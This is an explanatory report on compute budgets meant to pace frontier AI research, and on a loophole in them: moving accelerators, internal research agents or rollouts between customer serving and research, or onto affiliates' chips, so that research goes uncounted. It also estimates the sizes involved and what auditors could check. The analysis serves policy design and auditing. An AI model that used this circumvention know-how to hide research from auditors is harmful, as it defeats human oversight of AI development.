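# Moving AI chips between customer service and research: a loophole in compute budgets

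## What a compute budget for AI research limits

A compute budget for AI research limits how much of its computing power an AI developer may use to make its own models more capable. A government could impose one by law, several developers could agree on one, or a single company could commit to one on its own. The industry uses "compute" to mean the computing power of accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The natural unit is the chip-hour, which is one accelerator in use for one hour. If a developer owns several types of chip, their hours are converted to those of a common type.

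The idea of a compute budget comes from a debate about "pacing", which means deliberately moderating the speed at which the most capable AI systems improve. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the tools that pacing would need, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Compute budgets are among the more concrete responses to that request. They usually let a developer use the rest of its chips to serve customers, but those chips can equally be used for research. Compute is fungible, meaning that one unit can replace another. This makes diversion possible, where research compute is missing from the research total because of when it ran, how it was labelled or whose chips it ran on.

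### What the chips do

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which accelerators multiply with other numbers at great speed. In training, the chips repeatedly run the model over text, images or code, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters slightly. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and the chips only compute the model's output, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and training takes about six, because training also has to work backwards through the model to find the corrections. Training and inference differ far more in the amount of computation than in the kind, as Westenberg explains for general readers in *Is Compute the New Oil?*

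Inference is called customer serving when the request comes from an outside user, and research inference when it comes from inside the developer and supports AI research. Research inference includes testing a new model, producing data for the next one, and running an internal research agent, which is an AI system that carries out research or engineering tasks for its own developer. The same model and the same chip may be used for all of this work.

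Reinforcement learning uses both inference and training. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, many times, and each attempt is called a rollout. A grader scores each rollout, perhaps by running the repaired program against a set of tests, and a training step then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing rollouts is inference, though its only purpose is training, so sorting jobs by what the chip computes would put rollouts in the same category as serving customers.

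### Why inference needs a limit too

Two earlier rules, US Executive Order 14110 and the European Union's AI Act, used the compute that went into training a model as a sign that it might be dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list inference among the loopholes in that approach, but they were concerned with identifying risky models. A research budget has a further reason to count inference, because running AI models has become a way of doing research.

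Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In September 2026 the company said that roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering inside it at any given time, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Agents use a lot of compute, since a single task can involve hundreds of calls to a model as the agent reads files, writes code, finds an error and tries again. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect.

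A compute account records the work of AI agents, which takes accelerator time, but not the work of human researchers. A budget that limited only training runs would therefore leave out much of the research workforce, because a developer could stop all large training runs and still have agents design the next one, write its code and prepare its data. So the budget also has to count research inference, which is the activity that most resembles what the developer sells.

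### Caps and floors

A compute budget can be either a research cap or a serving floor. A research cap sets the maximum share or amount of compute that a developer may use to improve its models. A serving floor sets the minimum share that must go to customers, which limits research indirectly by leaving less compute for it.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, centres on the floor. In its example, each developer would use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. A developer with 100,000 identical chips and a two-week reporting period (the span over which it totals and declares its use) would have 33.6 million chip-hours to account for. At least 23.5 million would go to customers and 8.4 million to safety,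 leaving at most about 1.7 million for capabilities, equivalent to 5,000 chips running round the clock.

The scheme requires safety research to be transparent because a regulator would struggle to tell it from capabilities research, and much real work is both. The AI Futures Project would have the developer publish the code and results of everything it runs on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to advance its own models would fund the work alone, while its competitors could use the results. Safety work would still advance capabilities somewhat. When the group modelled the effect of its shares, it assumed that this work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effective research share to 10%.

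A serving floor of 100% becomes a pause, because any chip that is not serving customers has to stand idle. The group offers this version as a stopgap and names two weaknesses: developers might produce training data ahead of time and store it, and human engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published in November 2026, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each developer regularly publish how it has divided its compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. A cap would then move compute away from capabilities research. The cap would cover any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, including experiments, data generation, training and the internal inference that serves them. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while customers receive 51%. In a repost under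 the same title on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by a year, though they have little confidence in any single detail.

A floor on customer service and a cap on research can allow the same amount of research, but they require different audits. Under a floor, a developer gains by overstating customer use, so the auditor tests whether the recorded customer use is real. Under a cap, the developer gains by leaving research out, so the auditor has to look for research that is missing from the records or listed under another heading. That is usually harder in any kind of audit. The budget also needs a rule for idle chips. If 7 chips in 100 are idle and 15 do research, research takes 15% of the chips owned but about 16% of the chips in use,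 so the developer meets a 15% cap only if idle chips count toward the total.

Both schemes are proposals, and no law or company pledge is known to have adopted either, though one may have been missed. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the nearest measures, which Anthropic took on its own in November 2026. The company delayed the training of its next leading model by at least six weeks and set a trial waiting period of 14 days before a newly trained model may do capabilities research for its successor. The article lists no commitment on compute shares. Disclosure is also mostly voluntary. The Institute for Progress finds that companies in the United States have minimal legal duties to publish a breakdown of their compute use. It would like them to publish one but recommends against a mandate.

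### The case for budgets, and the doubts

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development to gain time. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to make the models behave as intended. He rejects a full pause. His five principles for legislation, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing itself. The proposal to gain time through a compute budget comes from other people.

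Compute is a good target for limits because chips are physical, can be counted and come from very few manufacturers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verifying what developers do. The AI Futures Project adds the political reason that a percentage limit applies to all companies alike. A regulator who judges each company's risk could punish one that the government dislikes, and nobody could prove the bias. Developers can still earn revenue from the compute they may not use for research, and the Institute for Progress sees a public benefit in moving resources from the riskiest research to the wider use of existing AI.

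In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, however, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute say they are not certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially since governments may regulate badly. Slower progress could delay new medicines and reduce growth. They would prepare now but shift resources only once automated research crossed a threshold of severe risk, a much more conditional policy than a standing 70% floor.

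Compute may also be the wrong thing to ration. Scher argues that if governments control compute alone, progress will continue through better data and algorithms. He cites an investigation of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half of them needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. If the 5,000 chips left over in the example above were H100s, they would make 625 clusters of that size. This probably overstates the problem, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and it takes a lot of compute to find out which. A tight budget therefore limits testing ideas at scale more than coming up with them. Efficiency still matters, though. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, commented in a personal capacity that much of the recent acceleration appears to come from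 getting more out of each unit of compute, so a measure of the resulting models would be a better basis for pacing than compute alone. The comment is reproduced by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant share gains most of its time early, when capabilities are low. The group would rather gain that time late, when systems are more dangerous and also more useful for safety work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the baseline case, taking it from customers early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one point of the best rule tested that also cuts research. These figures depend on the model's calibration and should not be read as forecasts.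 If they were roughly right, though, a serving floor would reserve compute for customers that safety work could use.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped entirely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the ground lost by pacing would be acceptable because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar view of limits on compute, partly because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last, so giving up a large share loses less ground than one might expect. But if a large cut in compute sets American developers back only a little, it also slows AI research less than its size suggests.

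### Three levels of fungibility

All these arguments assume that the budget limits research. Whether it does depends on how research can take the place of serving customers, which can happen at three levels, each further from the chip than the last.

At the first level, a chip switches workloads. For example, an accelerator serves customers in the afternoon, then loads other software and trains a model at night. Moving compute between uses is an ordinary management decision. The Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google cut the allocation of a team under Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known researchers, in favour of another project. Those chips were not taken from customer service, but taking them from there would be the same sort of decision. Because the chip's workload changes, a record of what each chip ran, and when, would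 show the switch.

At the second level, the same model runs on the same chip, but the requests come from an internal research agent instead of a customer. They might also come through an account that is recorded as a customer's but serves the developer's own research. A meter on the chip would register nothing unusual, since the change is in who controls the account and how the answers are used. How the answers are used matters even when the customer is genuine, because the developer can later train on the exchanges. Dean and Larsen therefore report customer use that feeds back into training separately.

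At the third level, the work moves to another company's chips. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside firm that generates training data or runs reinforcement-learning rollouts and sends back the graded results. An affiliate (a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it) could do the same. The developer's declaration of its own chip-hours would then be complete and correct but omit the research. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside. An auditor would have to check this promise against contracts, payments and incoming data, because the developer's own chips would hold no record of the work.

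## How compute is split today and what a small diversion adds

The effect of a diversion depends on how large customer serving is compared with research. The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public. It filed the disclosure document, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. Most of that compute went to research and development. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third served customers.

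Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, has compiled a similar breakdown for three developers in 2025. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The Anthropic row is based on press reports of $4.1 billion in training costs and a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch AI infers from the revenue and margin that serving cost $2.7 billion.

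| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Serving as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, and they were probably a little low. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion, about 7% more than the two figures in the table combined.

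All three developers spent more on research than on serving, so a 70% serving floor would reverse the present split. If spending roughly reflects how chips are divided, Anthropic would have to more than double the share of its compute that serves customers, and Z.ai would have to multiply its share by about fifteen. This suggests that a floor would be hardest on developers with few customers.

### What dollar figures hide about chip-hours

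A compute budget counts chip-hours, which vary in price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill rose to $9.863 billion, according to Sacra, an investor research site. About $5.0 billion of this paid for compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable compute on multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which cites an amended version of the filing. So about half of the bill bought less than half of the chip-hours. The accounts overstate research's share of the chips if the expensive hours went mainly to research, and understate it if they went mainly to customers.

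The distortion could be large. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 in 2024 for an hour on the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. Suppose that serving accounts for 30% of spending, and that chips cost $1.50 an hour for serving and $2.50 for research. Serving then uses 42% of the chip-hours. If the prices are swapped, it uses about 20%.

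Prices may well differ by use, because developers tend to put their newest chips where they help most. Tom's Hardware, citing the broker Mirae Asset, reports that xAI (now SpaceXAI) moved its main training work to a newer data centre, Colossus 2. Anthropic uses the older and more mixed chips of Colossus 1 for inference. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic's own software layer also spreads work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Epoch AI converts such a mix to a common chip type by comparing each chip's theoretical 8-bit operations per second. That is a reasonable standard, but inference often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory, so two chips that count as equal may serve customers at different speeds.

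Epoch AI also estimates how many chips OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each use. For OpenAI, it starts from the electrical capacity the company disclosed, about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was then selling, and divides the power by what each type of chip draws in a working server. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

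The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power capacity. That is roughly 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, depending on how many of the chips are Amazon's Trainium2. The comparison also shows that spending is a poor guide to how many chips a company has. By this account, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's chips may be cheaper, its growth may have come late in the year, or the accounting may differ.

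These totals cover research and inference together. Even if Epoch AI split them, they would be far too rough for enforcing a cap. Five per cent of OpenAI's estimated fleet is 87,000 chips, and the 90% interval for the whole fleet spans more than ten times that number.

The estimates also depend on whose compute is counted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude from their own data centres, and Anthropic pays for the chips and books all the revenue. Epoch AI thinks this came to roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft, by contrast, OpenAI did not pay for the chips. Including or excluding such compute changes the estimates by around 10–25%. A developer may also be unable to divert these chips to research, because it may have no operational control over chips that a cloud company runs.

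### How much compute internal agents take

Anthropic's figure of roughly 30,000 agents covers its most-used internal platform, so the total may be higher. The count is hard to convert into chip-hours because an agent may spend much of its time waiting for a test to finish, and a group of chips can serve many agents at once.

As a rough guide, suppose each agent uses one H100-equivalent on average, which is probably an overestimate. The 30,000 agents would then use less than 3% of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Their share would be smaller today, since the company's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The experiments that agents start, such as training runs on small models, may use much more compute than the agents themselves.

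But if a tight cap let a developer with a million chips use only 5% of them for capabilities research, the same 30,000 agents would take 30,000 of the 50,000 chips allowed. The developer would then have good reason to want its agents' work to count as something other than capabilities research.

### Which use gives way when chips are scarce

When compute is scarce, paying customers often get priority. Researchers at Google sometimes feel they lose out to customers for the company's TPUs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*. One of them, Andrew Dai, wanted to improve how AI models understand images. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to do this, and left to start a company.

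Google does not treat all research this way, though. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the leadership makes sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build leading models. Dai also recalled that in 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run. So exploratory research at Google gives way to both customers and the main model.

OpenAI decided to close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business products built on a new model, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. This is evidence that OpenAI will withdraw a product to free chips, but weaker evidence that it would move them to research, since the compute went from one group of customers towards another.

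Anthropic seems to have protected research more. According to The Decoder, its programming interface for customers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April 2026, so it was down for almost 23 hours. The usual standard of 99.99% would allow 13 minutes. The Decoder attributes the outages to the shortage of compute, and some business customers left. Yet most of Anthropic's compute spending for the first half of the year went to research. Some outages may have had other causes, but the company evidently did not move enough chips to serving customers to prevent them.

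So scarcity alone does not determine whether chips go to customers or research. Developers prioritize paying customers over speculative projects, but they protect the research that goes into their next model, which is the research a cap would cut.

### What diverting a tenth of serving adds

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had slightly more than 1,000,000 H100-equivalent chips at the end of 2025. Under the AI Futures Project's 70/25/5 split, a developer with 1,000,000 would use 700,000 to serve customers, 250,000 for safety research and 50,000 for capabilities research. If it moved a tenth of its serving chips to capabilities research, that research would have 120,000 chips, or 12% of the total instead of 5%. Serving would fall only from 70% to 63%.

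More generally, let *s* be the share of compute that serves customers, *c* the research cap and *m* the fraction of serving that the developer diverts. Research grows from *c* to *c* + *ms*, which is growth by a factor of

1 + *ms*/*c*

The factor is large when serving is much bigger than the cap. The table below applies it to the 70/25/5 proposal, to Dean and Larsen's illustration of a 20% cap, and to a split of 30% serving and 70% research, which is roughly how Anthropic divided its spending in the first half of 2026.

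| Split | Serving | Research | Research after diverting a tenth of serving | Growth in research | Part of serving needed to double research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending, roughly | 30% | 70% | 73% | 4% | More than all of it |
| Dean and Larsen's illustration | 51% | 20% | 25% | 26% | 39% |
| 70/25/5 proposal | 70% | 5% | 12% | 140% | 7% |

Without a cap, moving a tenth of serving into research would hardly matter. A cap makes the same diversion large relative to the research allowed, and the tighter the cap, the more accurately an auditor has to measure serving. To keep hidden research below a tenth of the permitted amount, the auditor would have to know the amount of serving to within about 4% under Dean and Larsen's split, or 0.7% under the 70/25/5 split.

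The factor of 2.4 for the 70/25/5 split probably overstates the gain. If safety research also advances capabilities as much as the AI Futures Project assumed, the effective research share rises from 10% to 17%, a factor of 1.7. If cloud companies run 100,000 of the serving chips and the developer cannot redirect them, diverting a tenth of the rest adds 60,000 chips, and the factor on capped research falls to 2.2. Progress also grows more slowly than compute. Still, any of these smaller gains would defeat much of the purpose of a 5% cap.

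### When research is worth more than the sale

A chip earns nothing from customers on a day it does research, and this lost revenue is the main commercial reason not to divert chips. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the loss. If less than a third of its $8.945 billion compute bill went to serving customers, each dollar of serving compute brought in at least $5.50 of revenue. At about $2 per H100-equivalent hour, near the middle of Epoch AI's range, each chip-hour brought in around $11. The model developer's 70,000 diverted chips would run for 613 million hours in a year, so the developer would give up about $6.7 billion, a tenth of its sales.

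The true loss would probably be smaller, because a developer would first take chips from its least profitable customers or from free users. The chips' rental price is one guide to their value in a marginal use. The Decoder reports that renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which equals about two and a half H100s, cost $4.08 an hour in April 2026. That is roughly $1.60 per H100-equivalent hour, or $1 billion a year for the diverted chips.

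The revenue a developer loses by diverting chips from customer service also depends on how customers pay. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on usage, according to NDTV Profit, so the company usually lost a sale when it could not serve a request. The loss could be close to zero if a serving floor reserved more chips than customers wanted. That could happen because a 70% floor would more than double Anthropic's serving share, and long-term contracts can require a developer to pay for chips even if it doesn't use them.

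A well-funded developer could afford even the higher figure. thezvi notes that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments in mid-2026. The share sale would add $56 billion to $63 billion before costs, based on the price range and number of new shares in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The value of the research is harder to estimate, but the developer's own choices give some indication. A developer that is free to divide its compute will keep moving chips to research until one more chip would be worth as much serving customers. If it stops with two-thirds of its compute in research, an extra chip is worth about the same in either use at that point. A cap on research below two-thirds stops it earlier, while an extra chip is still worth more in research. The same is true of any cap that actually restricts the developer,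 because otherwise the developer would have no reason to exceed it.

The size of the gap depends on how quickly the returns to research fall. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of research compute is worth the same to the developer. The value of one more chip-hour is then inversely proportional to the research share. Cutting that share from two-thirds to 5% makes an extra chip-hour of research worth about 13 times what it was worth before the cap, and so about 13 times what selling one more chip-hour to customers was worth then. Diverting a tenth of serving would gain around eight times the value it gave up. With a 20% cap and a 51% serving share, that ratio would be around three. If returns fell more slowly, the ratios would be lower, but the incentive would still favour research.

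A cap on every developer might also change how much each one gains from research. thezvi reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If the cap also held rivals back, Anthropic would have less need to defend its position. But it would gain more from secretly exceeding the cap, since a few extra percentage points of compute for research would put it well ahead of developers that kept to 5%. The gain would grow if AI agents became better researchers, which may happen soon. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

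Lost sales are therefore a weak deterrent under a tight cap, and most of the deterrence would have to come from penalties and the chance of detection. Revenue might help with detection, because a developer that overstated its serving compute would report less revenue per chip-hour. But this check is too coarse to catch a diversion of a tenth. According to Sacra, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell 17% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to the price of short-term compute.

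## How fast accelerators move between serving and research

To divert a tenth of its serving chips to research, a developer has to find research those chips can do and start it on them. If the research uses the model that is already running, starting it takes no time. Otherwise, the time depends mainly on where the developer stores the research model and how many chips have to work on it together.

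### When nothing has to change

A chip that serves customers holds the model's parameters in its memory and works on many requests at once. A large model occupies several chips, often the eight in one server. Software forwards each request to a server with room for it. When an internal research agent sends a request to the same model, the software can forward it to the same server, and the chips process it alongside the customers' requests without stopping, loading anything or changing their connections.

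*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this general kind from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The system forwards a request to a running model in milliseconds. It uses the same program to run the model for customers' requests, batch jobs and reinforcement-learning rollouts, and only the request specifies the service level. A log of requests could therefore help to separate research from customer serving.

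Serving chips often have room for extra requests, because developers provide enough chips for the busiest moments. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed a day of real requests on eight Nvidia H800 chips and found that the chips used 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. The model was small and eight chips may have been more than it needed, so a developer short of compute would probably use much more of its chips' capacity. It could still add its agents' requests, but customers would then wait longer.

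A count of serving chips is therefore a poor measure of how much computing goes to customers. In the earlier example, 700,000 of a developer's million chips serve customers. If internal agents accounted for a tenth of the work on those chips, research would gain the equivalent of 70,000 chips, but the count of serving chips would still be 700,000.

An auditor would have to divide each chip's time among the requests, and even dividing it in proportion to tokens would be inexact. Shi and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, read 9,400 input tokens a second when the input was 4,000 tokens long, but only 2,300 when it was 128,000 tokens long. An agent that reads long files can therefore take about four times as much chip time per input token as a customer with a short question. If research agents tend to send longer requests than customers, dividing by tokens understates research's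 share of chip time.

Only research that uses the running model as it is can move this way. Agents cannot change its parameters, and a developer that wants them to use a better, unreleased model has to load that model first.

### The steps of a switch

Suppose the eight chips in a server run one model for customers, and the developer wants them to run another. The software that routes requests must first stop sending them to the server. If the server freed memory before then, new requests would reach a model that is no longer complete.

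The server then clears the requests it is already working on. It can finish them, which takes as long as the longest one. A short answer takes seconds, but a batch request may run for minutes. Aborting the requests is quicker but wastes the work already done. *ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) instead moves each request to another server by sending only the request's tokens so far. The receiving server then recomputes the KV cache, the intermediate results the model needs to continue.

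In ModelLess, recomputing the KV cache takes half a second for 4,000 tokens and about a minute for 128,000. The system can avoid recomputing the cache by saving it in the server's ordinary memory. Pausing and resuming a single request then takes five to six seconds in total, whatever the request's length.

Next, the server unloads the model. Shi and colleagues found that this took about one second for a 373-gigabyte version of GLM-5.2 on eight Nvidia H20 chips. The server already has a copy of the parameters in its ordinary memory, so the chips only have to release theirs. The first time the server unloads a model, it has to make that copy, which takes 80 to 108 seconds.

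Loading another model takes longest, unless the server has prepared it in advance. With a copy of GLM-5.2 in ordinary memory, the chips were ready in 2.9 to 4.4 seconds. Without one, a full start took 244 to 277 seconds, because the server had to read the parameters from disk and prepare the program for these chips. If the parameters are not on the server's disk either, downloading the 373 gigabytes would take another 75 seconds at the five gigabytes a second that Fu and colleagues assume for a fast commodity network.

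Researchers have made loading much faster in recent years. When Fu and colleagues wrote, the standard PyTorch software took 84 seconds to load LLaMA-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, onto eight chips. Their loader was 3.6 to 8.2 times as fast as existing ones. *BLITZSCALE* (2024) describes a system that copies parameters from other servers over the network and starts to answer requests before it has finished loading. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets many models share a pool of chips. Alibaba Cloud uses this system for dozens of models, and reports that it switches between them in less than a second and can serve up to seven from one chip. However, models that fit on one chip are much smaller than the leading ones.

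The network step depends on the new job. A model that fits in one server needs no new connections to other servers. For a training job across several servers, each server has to join a group that exchanges results, and each needs the current parameters. Gao and colleagues found that sending a full set of parameters from a research cluster to a serving cluster could take up to 145 seconds. They reduced this to 21 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters, mainly by sending only the parameters that had changed, which are typically fewer than 5% of the total.

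Finally, the new job starts. Inference can begin at once, but an interrupted training job has to reload its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. In tests on 64 chips, *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that each interruption delayed a training job by 63 seconds on average. A job without checkpoints has to start over.

Switching times matter more when chips switch often. If a developer moved a server to research every evening and back every morning, the server would lose a little over nine minutes a day, or 0.6% of its time, with the slowest start that Shi and colleagues measured. With prepared copies of both models, it would lose 11 seconds. Developers therefore have little need for fast switching if they move chips once a day, but they do need it to use the short gaps between customers' requests.

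### Lending idle servers to training

Companies had a financial reason to move chips between serving and training well before anyone proposed a compute budget. In October 2020, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a cluster of about 4,000 chips for serving. The share in use ranged from 42% before dawn to 95% at the evening peak. Meanwhile, new training jobs in a separate cluster waited more than 50 minutes on average for chips.

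*Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the published version of *Aryl*, describes a scheduler that lends idle inference servers to training. The software that manages inference predicts how many servers customers will need, then decides how many to lend and when to take them back. Lyra chooses which servers to return, aiming to interrupt as few training jobs as possible. It first takes back spare chips from jobs that can continue on fewer.

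The team simulated 15 days with records of 50,390 real training jobs and 7,704 chips. According to the 2022 version, lending alone raised the share of all chips in use from 52% to 66%, and the lent servers were more than 93% busy. The increase equals about 1,080 chips, although the inference chips were weaker than those built for training. Because the simulation used older and smaller models than today's, it is better evidence that lending works than of how much a current developer would gain.

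Lending whole servers also leaves a clear record. The inference scheduler and the training scheduler each keep a list of the servers they control, and a loan moves a server from one list to the other. An auditor with a record of every change to both lists could add up the chip-hours lent.

### DeepSeek's days and nights

The clearest public case of a model developer moving chips between serving and research is DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the V3 and R1 models. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the account DeepSeek published in early 2025 of how it served the two models. During the daytime peak in demand, DeepSeek ran inference on all its servers. At night, when demand was low, it used fewer servers for customers and gave the others to research and training.

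DeepSeek published figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Chinese time. Serving its two models to customers took 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each server had eight H800 chips, so serving used 2,224 chips at the peak and 1,814 on average. The difference of 410 chips comes to 9,840 chip-hours over the day. If the peak included every server, as DeepSeek's description suggests, up to 18% of the fleet's chip-hours were available for research.

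The actual amount of research may have been lower, since some of the released servers may have been idle or under repair. DeepSeek did not publish how many were busy. But 18% is almost twice the tenth of serving diverted in the earlier example, and DeepSeek released this much compute without turning customers away. This was normal practice, and DeepSeek described it openly, since no cap applied to the company.

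DeepSeek could easily move chips between serving and research because it served customers on chips that were also suitable for training. Its main calculations used the same number formats for both serving and training. Anyone who counted at midday would have found the whole fleet serving customers and missed its use for research at night, so the reporting period matters.

Demand at other developers may vary less or more over the day than it does at DeepSeek. A company with customers in every time zone would have fewer quiet hours than one whose customers are mostly in China. But Gao and colleagues examined a day of requests at Microsoft in which demand in the busiest minute was 1.7 times the average. A developer with just enough chips for that minute would leave about 41% of its serving capacity unused on average, compared with DeepSeek's 18%. It would need to keep some of that capacity spare,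 because demand also jumps from one second to the next.

No leading American developer is known to have published a similar count. Newer disclosures from China give more detail about the technology but less direct evidence about research. Alibaba Cloud describes switching accelerators between models that serve customers. Ant Group's study uses records of real demand but simulates most of the lending.

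### Rollouts on spare serving chips

Reinforcement learning fits spare serving chips better than other training does, because producing rollouts is inference. In Gao and colleagues' measurements, rollouts took over 70% of total training time. Rollouts can also tolerate delays of a few seconds, which customers often cannot.

ROSE avoids switching by keeping two models on each serving chip, one for customers and one for rollouts. Customers' requests have priority, so the rollouts lose memory and computing time when demand jumps and resume when it falls. Starting the rollout model on a serving chip takes at most five seconds.

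Gao and colleagues tested this with 16 to 48 training chips and 16 to 64 serving chips. With ROSE, training processed 1.3 to 3.3 times as many tokens per second as with comparable systems that could not borrow chips, and ROSE met its response-time targets. The models had only about 8 and 32 billion parameters, so two of them fit on the same chips more easily than two leading models would.

ModelLess instead gives the whole group of chips to one model at a time. Shi and colleagues studied a week of requests to less popular models that together had 1,100 chips. In their simulation, a model released its chips after 60 seconds without a request and reclaimed them when the next one arrived. Other work could use 38% of the chips' time if a restart took five seconds, but less than 8% if it took 240 seconds, even with the best waiting time for each model.

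Switching speed matters because most of the gaps between customer use are short. Half lasted about a minute or less, and customers reclaimed each chip about 99 times a day. But gaps of over an hour made up 59% of the total gap time, so a developer that can't switch quickly could still use these long gaps if it could predict them.

The 38% is an upper limit because the simulation assumes that other work is always waiting and ignores whether the idle chips are close enough together to run a large model. Popular models would also have fewer idle gaps. In a four-hour test on one real server, customers' median wait for the first token was under 0.2 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited 10 to 11 seconds. The borrowed chips ran batch requests in that test, and the team has not yet tested rollouts in the complete system.

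The models that Shi and colleagues first considered had about 4,000 chips, but roughly 3,000 of these were assigned to models that received no customer requests. Ant Group kept these models available in case it had to return to an older version or run later tests. This incidental finding may matter more to an auditor than the main ones, because a list of chips assigned to serving could include many that handle no requests.

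Chips can also switch tasks within a single training job. Some rollouts take much longer than others, so many chips finish early and wait. *TIDE* (2026) proposes that these chips start training on the completed rollouts while the other rollouts finish. The same chips would then do both inference and training within one step of the job.

### What slows or prevents a switch

Some chips suit one use much better than the other. ByteDance served customers mainly on Nvidia T4 chips and trained on the more powerful V100, which had twice as much memory in the test cluster. At most 21% of its training jobs could run on any type of chip. Google is working on inference chips with Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. Such chips could be slow or unusable for training, but they would still run the agents and rollouts used in research. Keeping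 separate chips for serving would therefore limit training much more than it would limit research inference.

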